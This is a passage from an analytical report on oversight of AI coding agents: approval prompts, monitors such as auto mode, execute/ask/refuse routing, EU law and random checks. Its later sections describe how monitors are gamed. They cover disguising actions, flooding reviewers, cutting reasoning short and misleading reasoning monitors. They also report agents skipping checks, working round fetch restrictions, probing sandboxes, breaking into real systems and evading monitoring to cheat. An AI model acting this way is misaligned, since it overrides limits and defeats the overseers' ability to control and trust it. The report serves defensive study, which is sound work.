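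Approval prompts can cause alarm fatigue because they interrupt people often, and automation bias because they present an action that a usually competent agent has already chosen. Showing fewer prompts should reduce alarm fatigue but may not reduce automation bias. As agents improve, "yes" becomes the right answer more often, so people may check the agents' actions less because they trust them more.

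The low catch rate early in the sessions suggests that fatigue within the session was not the only cause. Automation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that testers who already used coding agents had learned to click through prompts before the study began.

### What users do with prompts

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users are evidently willing to refuse approval when the request is worth reading.

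This figure doesn't mean plan review is 13 times better at catching danger, because people often reject a plan when they want a different design or the agent misunderstood the task, and most individual commands probably deserve approval. It does show that people engage with plans, so a plan is a good place to mention anything irreversible. If the shop's agent listed the branches in its plan and identified those on the shared server, the owner could correct it before any command ran.

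Many users also remove the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had rules that let shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% had rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allow any program in a language such as Python. At some point, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

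These choices are understandable, because a developer who has approved 200 harmless Python commands learns that the next one is probably harmless too. But too many approval requests can lead to a harmful command running without one.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade them on the harm and permission scales described earlier. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for harm, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

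The comparison used real projects, so it avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but it is weakened by the fact that users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have worked on less sensitive systems, while cautious developers may have kept manual approval for production work, where there is more to damage.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each were seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode or how often they missed harm, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

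Manual mode also doesn't always involve a human decision. Many users have broad rules that let actions run without a prompt, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run that way. Auto mode ignores those rules. The comparison may therefore reflect how people set up manual approval more than how well they review the prompts they see. It is weak evidence about human judgment, but it is still relevant to choosing a default.

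### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic presents this evidence against manual review but still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after auto mode has blocked several actions, so the sessions with the most blocked actions can end up with the kind of review that performed badly in the study.

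The recommendation makes sense if human review is added to the monitor instead of replacing it. In the earlier example, a human review cost $4 and each action had a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Adding the testers to auto mode would have caught 0.57% more of the dangerous commands. If false alarms are ignored, that gain justifies a $4 review once the possible loss exceeds about $700,000. A poor reviewer can therefore be worth paying for when the action is a change to a large company's main database, but not when it is an ordinary file edit. The calculation also ignores the effect of each extra review on the reviewer's attention, which is another reason to keep such reviews rare.

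Reviewing a production change is also different from answering a prompt in the middle of a coding session. The engineer knows the system, expects danger, and can set aside time to read the change. None of the 1,053 testers was in that position. The ScopeJudge labels suggest that attentive experts can do well, so Anthropic's two pieces of advice don't have to conflict.

But nobody has shown that rarer and better-explained requests would bring ordinary reviewers close to that standard. The decline after 50 prompts and the high rejection rate for plans are encouraging, but the 17% catch rate early in a session is not, because most of those testers approved the dangerous command even though they had seen few prompts. A good experiment would give developers only one or two requests per session, about their own projects, and vary how well each request explained the consequences. It would have to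 count both the dangerous actions they stopped and the harmless ones they rejected.

Better explanations also carry a risk if the agent writes them, because a fluent justification may persuade the person to approve a mistake, just as it could persuade a monitor. A person needs some explanation, but ordinary software can supply the key facts. For the shop's branches, these would include where each branch is stored, who last changed it, and whether a backup exists.

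### Execute, ask or refuse

A system can ask rarely only if it can identify when asking is useful. Chen and colleagues argue that most monitors do this badly because they sort actions only into safe and unsafe. These monitors count both an ambiguous payment and the theft of a password as unsafe, although the user can clarify the payment and should never approve the theft. Safety Sentry, a four-billion-parameter model, instead sorts actions into those to execute, those to ask the user about, and those to refuse.

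It learned from a set of rules for each answer. Reading data and making small, contained changes should normally go ahead. Stealing credentials, leaking internal data and destroying audit records call for refusal whatever the user wants. Five situations call for a question:

- Essential information is missing, such as the amount of a payment.
- The user's authority is unclear, for example because someone else supposedly gave permission.
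- A single action has large and irreversible effects, even if the user has authorised it on paper.
- The target is ambiguous, such as one of two files with the same name.
- The action relies on something that nobody has checked, such as whether a support ticket is really resolved.

Most of these need something only a person can supply. The last often doesn't, because the agent can look up the ticket itself. Sending such cases to a person wastes that person's attention.

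Chen and colleagues built 9,203 examples. About half came from agents working on real business software that the researchers ran themselves, including a password manager, a medical records system and a code repository. The rest came from existing tests. Two language models labelled every example, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

The table gives results on 1,436 test examples. A needless question means the model asked about an action it should have run without asking, and a missed question means it ran an action it should have asked about first. The last column gives the share of actions the model refused out of those it should have refused.

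| Model | Overall accuracy | Needless questions | Missed questions | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |

Safety Sentry had trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same rules, and the other models had not. Much of its lead probably comes from learning how those rules treat borderline cases. On an email service it had never seen in training, its accuracy fell to 85.4% and needless questions rose to 16.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8% for accuracy on the same test, but with only 198 examples, the difference is about nine examples and could be chance.

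Even the 5.1% rate may be too high for everyday use. About a third of the test examples called for a question, but a much smaller share of an agent's actions would in ordinary work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions call for a question and the other 990 should run. Safety Sentry would ask about nine or ten useful questions and 50 needless ones. At the rate for the unfamiliar email service, it would ask about 163 needless ones. In Anthropic's study, people who had answered that many prompts were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands.

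An operator can make Safety Sentry ask more or less often without training it again. If refusal is not the most likely answer, the software calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and runs the action if q reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the model gives a 55% probability to executing, 40% to asking and 5% to refusing, so that q is about 0.58. Chen and colleagues found that the best balance between needless and missed questions came at a threshold of 0.38 for a customer support system, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.78 for the password manager. The same scores would let the action run on the first two systems but lead to a question on the third.

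The thresholds minimise the sum of the two error rates, giving a needless question the same weight as a missed one, so this isn't routing by stakes, although it looks like it. An operator following the earlier cost rule would give missed questions more weight as the possible loss grew, and would probably set the password manager's threshold even higher.

Safety Sentry can also take a user's preferences into account. In one test, a short user profile changed the right answer, for example by giving standing permission for a routine update. Safety Sentry was right in 87.0% of these cases, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Such a profile could reduce needless questions without the danger of a rule that allows every Python program. But permissions go out of date, and in a separate test with 100 cases, conflicting or outdated profiles lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

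The evaluation stops once the system decides to ask, without anyone answering the question, so the results show that a model can learn when to involve a human, but not that the human would make a good decision.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This wording doesn't require a human to approve every action, so it is compatible with routing by stakes.

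The system's provider must make it possible for the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If both people defer to the system, they will catch no more errors than one person would.

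Besides human oversight, the Act sets other requirements for high-risk systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these cover matters such as risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite these other requirements.

Article 14's requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias is modest, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still click "approve". Its requirement that oversight be effective is stronger, but it sets no minimum catch rate. A company could give its staff training, a clear display and a stop button without ever measuring whether these stop dangerous actions. It could check this by planting harmless test cases, as Anthropic did.

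These requirements don't yet apply as of December 2026, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

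Most coding agents will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no legal category for agents. How the Act treats an agent depends on the field it works in, what it does, and whose rights it affects. The paper's overview classes an agent that screens job applications as high-risk but does not list coding agents as such. The stakes under the Act therefore depend mainly on a system's intended use, whereas routing assesses the stakes of each action. A recruitment agent is high-risk even when it is only scheduling an interview, while a coding agent about to delete a company's backups may not be.

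### Matching approval to risk and reversibility

The consensus from the 2026 Singapore meeting on AI safety comes closer to routing individual actions. Because people can't approve every step of a long task, it calls for human decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It lists advance approval alongside live monitoring, batch review of actions, and AI-assisted oversight. The Singapore government's framework, which the consensus cites, calls for checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and at limits set by users.

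OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Watching suits cases where a series of small steps could cause harm, but it takes the user's full attention, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the consensus, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. This is good evidence that experts agree, but it doesn't show that the recommended checkpoints work. Reversibility is still a sensible basis for deciding when to ask for approval, because a mistaken approval matters less if somebody can undo the action. The same reasoning supports making actions reversible where possible, for example by moving the shop's old branches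 to an archive for 30 days. The owner could then review the archive once, at a convenient time, instead of approving every deletion.

The consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works well for common, recoverable mistakes, which soon show up in an agent's record. It is riskier for rare disasters, because even a long record without serious harm can't rule them out. A good record on file edits is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle a production database. Operators therefore need separate records for different kinds of action, and they may never collect enough evidence to justify removing human approval for the most damaging kinds.

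## How the routing can be gamed, and what limits this

Routing gives most actions light checks, so anyone who wants a dangerous action to run has a reason to make it look routine. In the arithmetic at the start, the system's overall miss rate depended on d, the share of dangerous actions sent to the thorough check. But an attacker only needs to get one dangerous action sent to the light check. With the same miss rates, that action's chance of getting through rises from 10% to 50%, even if the system routes every other dangerous action correctly.

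### Who might game it

Outsiders can plant text where an agent will read it. They usually can't change the monitor or its rules, but they can try many times and lose little when an attempt fails.

An agent under pressure to finish its task may game the routing even without an attacker. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Such an agent can avoid oversight without planning to, because getting around a restriction may also bypass the check.

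This tendency varies a lot between models. Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 59%, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Ordinary tasks usually have a legitimate solution, so the rates in everyday use should be much lower.

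A model with its own aims is the hardest case, because it might deliberately choose actions that the monitor will rate as harmless. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said it did not see such models in practice. Its later simulated case studies describe models that acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human co-worker.

Training can also produce a model that works against its monitor just to succeed at tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model the company deliberately trained on 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, this model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic also ran its cybersecurity simulations on several public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

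### Actions that look minor

A dangerous action can look acceptable even when nobody has disguised it. Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of three of the security-test incidents described earlier, in which Claude models broke into real systems. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's session looked unusually similar to a normal capture-the-flag exercise, in which breaking into a target is the assigned task. Auto mode's instructions exempt the intended activities of such exercises from blocking, so the monitor probably applied that exemption to a real break-in.

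An agent's reasoning can also make its actions look harmless. Another Anthropic monitor reviews sessions afterwards, including the agent's reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

But removing the reasoning would have hidden the research model's incident, because the monitor flagged nothing in that model's tool calls or their results. Even with the reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and acting on either alarm, would have caught all three incidents, but it would also roughly double the cost of monitoring and add false alarms.

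An attacker can also spread harm over small steps, like the three in DreamGuard's example that together published a confidential document. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), from the AI safety testing company Apollo Research, describes the choice this creates for a monitor's developers. They can have the monitor step in when the agent makes a risky change, or wait until the agent runs or publishes that change. Stepping in early blocks some work that would never have done harm, but waiting gives the monitor only a few chances to act, so an attacker has fewer steps to disguise.

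### Reasoning cut short or wasted

Sending a risky action to longer reasoning doesn't help if an attacker can make the model stop early. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with a prompt, found by human testers, that made models reason less. They added it to an attack that showed the model 64 examples of the wrong behaviour, and compared this with a standard attack of the same type. The prompt greatly reduced o1-mini's reasoning, and the attack worked well. The prompt reduced o1-preview's reasoning less, and the attack was less successful, though the researchers warn that a different prompt might have worked. Both models date from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models.

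Zaremba and colleagues also checked whether their other attacks had worked in the same way. In most cases the amount of reasoning hardly changed under attack, and in some it increased.

Unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model got stuck in unproductive loops. The comparison can't prove this, since a difficult case might both take longer and be easier to attack. But their automated attacker sometimes discovered on its own that it could distract the model, which then used an abnormally large amount of reasoning.

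Later research confirms that attackers can prolong a model's reasoning. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that tamper with a model's training, slow it down through material it retrieves, or interfere with its ability to stop. The survey focuses mainly on the extra computation these attacks cause. In a routing system, such an attack could also leave little of the model's reasoning budget for the risky action.

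An unclear request can waste reasoning even when no one is attacking the system. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often notice early that a question lacks necessary information, but then repeatedly doubt themselves and speculate about what the user meant. They also tend to reason too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones. An agent told to delete "old branches" may therefore use up its reasoning on guesses when it could ask the owner.

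### Exhausting the reviewer

Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. The reviewer tires according to the formula given earlier and has a capacity of 25 reviews. Turan compared a system that escalates 88% of harmless actions with one that escalates 26%.

| Harmless actions before the malicious one | Attack success with heavy escalation | Attack success with lighter escalation |
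|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 0% |
| About 110 | About 80% | 10% |
| About 250 | About 80% | About 80% |

With heavy escalation, the reviewer has handled about 44 requests after 50 harmless actions, so their reliability has fallen to about 60%. With lighter escalation, the attack success rate stays at 0% until the attacker has supplied about 100 harmless actions. The reviewer eventually becomes just as tired, but only after more than three times as many harmless actions.

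The 0% implies that the malicious action always reaches the reviewer. But a system that escalates less uses a higher risk threshold, so it may let a malicious action with a low risk score run without review. An attacker who can make the action look minor therefore doesn't need to tire the reviewer.

Flooding reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's study wouldn't help an attacker much, because most attacks would succeed even early in a session. Auto mode's performance didn't decline as sessions went on in that study, which is a good reason to send doubtful actions to a monitor before a person.

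### What testers found

Apollo Research spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic says the attacks covered general failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public.

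Apollo then used a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The results on the second set are better evidence than the combined figure, because the first set included attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the monitor. They suggest that the improvement extends to new attacks, at least to those by the same testers. Attackers who studied the strengthened monitor might do better. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes increased false alarms.

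Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as an estimate of how many dangerous actions auto mode misses in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate in ordinary use isn't necessarily lower, though. Overeager actions can be harder to recognise because they resemble helpful work, and the monitor missed 17% of them in Anthropic's earlier test.

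The earlier test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, also did not cover every kind of attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that an outside researcher later got past auto mode, and that in a few runs the monitor blocked the agent's own attempt to limit the damage.

Trębacz and colleagues report that both human testers and automated attacks misled OpenAI's Auto-review into approving commands, though they don't say how often. OpenAI is fixing these cases but doesn't expect such monitors to provide firm guarantees.

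Auto-review does not protect against scheming, so Trębacz and colleagues recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including monitors that read the agent's reasoning. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor of this kind.

### Defences and their costs

One defence is to base the routing on facts an attacker can't fake. An attacker can claim in a planted document that a repository is private, but software can check the repository's actual status. For the same reason, auto mode withholds tool results from its monitor. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the monitor doesn't need to read the file, because sending them conflicts with the user's request regardless of what prompted the agent to do so.

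This deprives the monitor of context it would have needed in the earlier cases of the cancelled job and the police tip. The facts also have to be correct. In the security-test incidents, the statement that the models had no internet access was false.

A system can also apply more scrutiny whenever it is unsure, so that an attacker gains nothing by making an action hard to understand. ClawSentry does this by letting later checks raise a risk rating more easily than lower it. This caution causes more false alarms, which an attacker can exploit to flood a human reviewer. Turan's heavy escalation came from this kind of cautious threshold. A system can reduce this danger by sending unclear actions to a stronger monitor first, and to a person only if that monitor can't settle the matter.

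Requiring a minimum amount of reasoning before a risky action makes it harder to cut the reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues point out that monitors can also flag unusually short reasoning, though this signal is weaker for newer models that can reason without writing it down. The delay is small if the minimum applies only to the few irreversible actions in a session. But the system then has to recognise those actions, so an attacker who makes a risky action look minor also avoids the minimum.

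Requiring a minimum amount of reasoning doesn't stop an attacker from wasting it, so there should be an upper limit as well. When a model reaches that limit without a clear decision, the system should send the action to another check. Otherwise, an attacker could get an action through by distracting the model. The extra check delays decisions on problems that need long thought. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) notes that existing methods of limiting reasoning don't identify whether a model is reflecting too much or stuck in repetition. It proposes a method called RADAR, which requires access to the model's internals and looks for these states in its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next.

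Absolute bans remove arguments about whether the user gave permission. Besides auto mode's built-in ban on sending code or secrets outside, companies can add bans on actions even when a user asks for them. Codex has a partial version. According to OpenAI, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

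Bans can stop legitimate work, and a user who responds by switching off all checks ends up with less protection than before. A ban also works only if the monitor detects the banned action, so it doesn't stop a leak that looks like an ordinary upload.

Stopping an agent after repeated denials limits how many times it can try to get a dangerous action past the monitor. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Auto mode's limits are three in a row or 20 in a session. If a monitor misses 10% of dangerous attempts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that one gets through is 27% before the third denial, 65% before the tenth and 88% before the twentieth. The limit on consecutive denials is the strictest, but in Codex any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count.

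Real retries are unlikely to be independent. When Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's session from points where auto mode would have blocked it, the model often tried a similar action and the monitor blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block. These experiments were limited, and Anthropic doesn't know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

The downside of this defence depends on what happens when the agent reaches the limit. Ending the session is safest but may discard legitimate work. Handing control to the user preserves the work but can leave a tired user to judge the most doubtful actions.

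### Random deep checks

The defences above can all fail if a dangerous action looks harmless to every rule. Random deep checks help because they select actions regardless of how risky they look, and an attacker can't predict which ones. If the system gives a share s of low-stakes actions a deep check, and that check catches a share c of harmful steps, the chance of catching a scheme with n steps is

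1 − (1 − s × c)ⁿ.

Suppose the system checks 5% of actions, each check has a 90% chance of catching a harmful step, and the scheme has 20 steps. Each step then has a 4.5% chance of exposing the scheme, so the chance that at least one step exposes it is about 60%. This assumes that every step is recognisable as part of the scheme and that the checks are independent. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

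| Situation | Chance of catching the scheme |
|---|---|
| All 20 steps are recognisable and checks are independent | 60% |
| The check recognises either every step of a scheme or none | 58% |
| Only five steps are recognisable | 21% |
| Only five steps are recognisable, and the check catches half of them | 12% |
| Only one step is recognisable | 4.5% |
| The system checks every action in 5% of sessions | 5% |

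The most important factor is whether a check can recognise the individual steps as harmful. A deep check of moving a file into a folder may find nothing wrong, because the harm depends on a link that the agent hasn't created yet. An attacker who spreads the harm across enough steps could leave only one that a check would recognise.

Shared mistakes matter much less at this sampling rate, because the system seldom checks more than two steps of the same scheme and so rarely gets many independent chances to catch it. If the check has a 90% chance of recognising the whole scheme and a 10% chance of missing all of it, the figure falls only from 60% to 58%.

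Which schemes the system catches depends on whether it selects whole sessions or single actions for deep checks. If it checks 5% of sessions in full, a scheme carried out in one session has a 95% chance of receiving no deep check. But a full review can connect steps that look harmless separately. If it recognises 90% of schemes made up of such steps, checking 5% of sessions catches 4.5% of them, while checking single actions in isolation catches none. A system could divide its checks between the two methods.

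A check made before an action runs can stop the rest of the scheme, but one made afterwards may only reveal the damage. If the harm happens at the tenth of 20 recognisable steps, only the first ten checks can prevent it, and the chance that they do is about 37%. For a single disastrous action, the chance is 4.5%.

Random checks are affordable if a monitor does them. At the prices in the earlier worked example, checking 500 of 10,000 low-stakes actions would cost $25 with the reasoning monitor and $2,000 with a human, who would also get tired. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions would add to the cost by raising about 25 false alarms.

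Random checks can also measure how much danger the light checks let through, but they can't rule out rare disasters. Even if perfect checks of 500 actions found nothing, up to about 0.6% of low-stakes actions (60 in 10,000) could still be dangerous, using the same 95% confidence level as before.

Reviewing only a sample of transcripts can leave an incident undetected for months. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. One of the four security-test incidents happened in January, but the company found it only after it began searching for such cases in the summer. It has since added a monitor to its internal evaluations that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.
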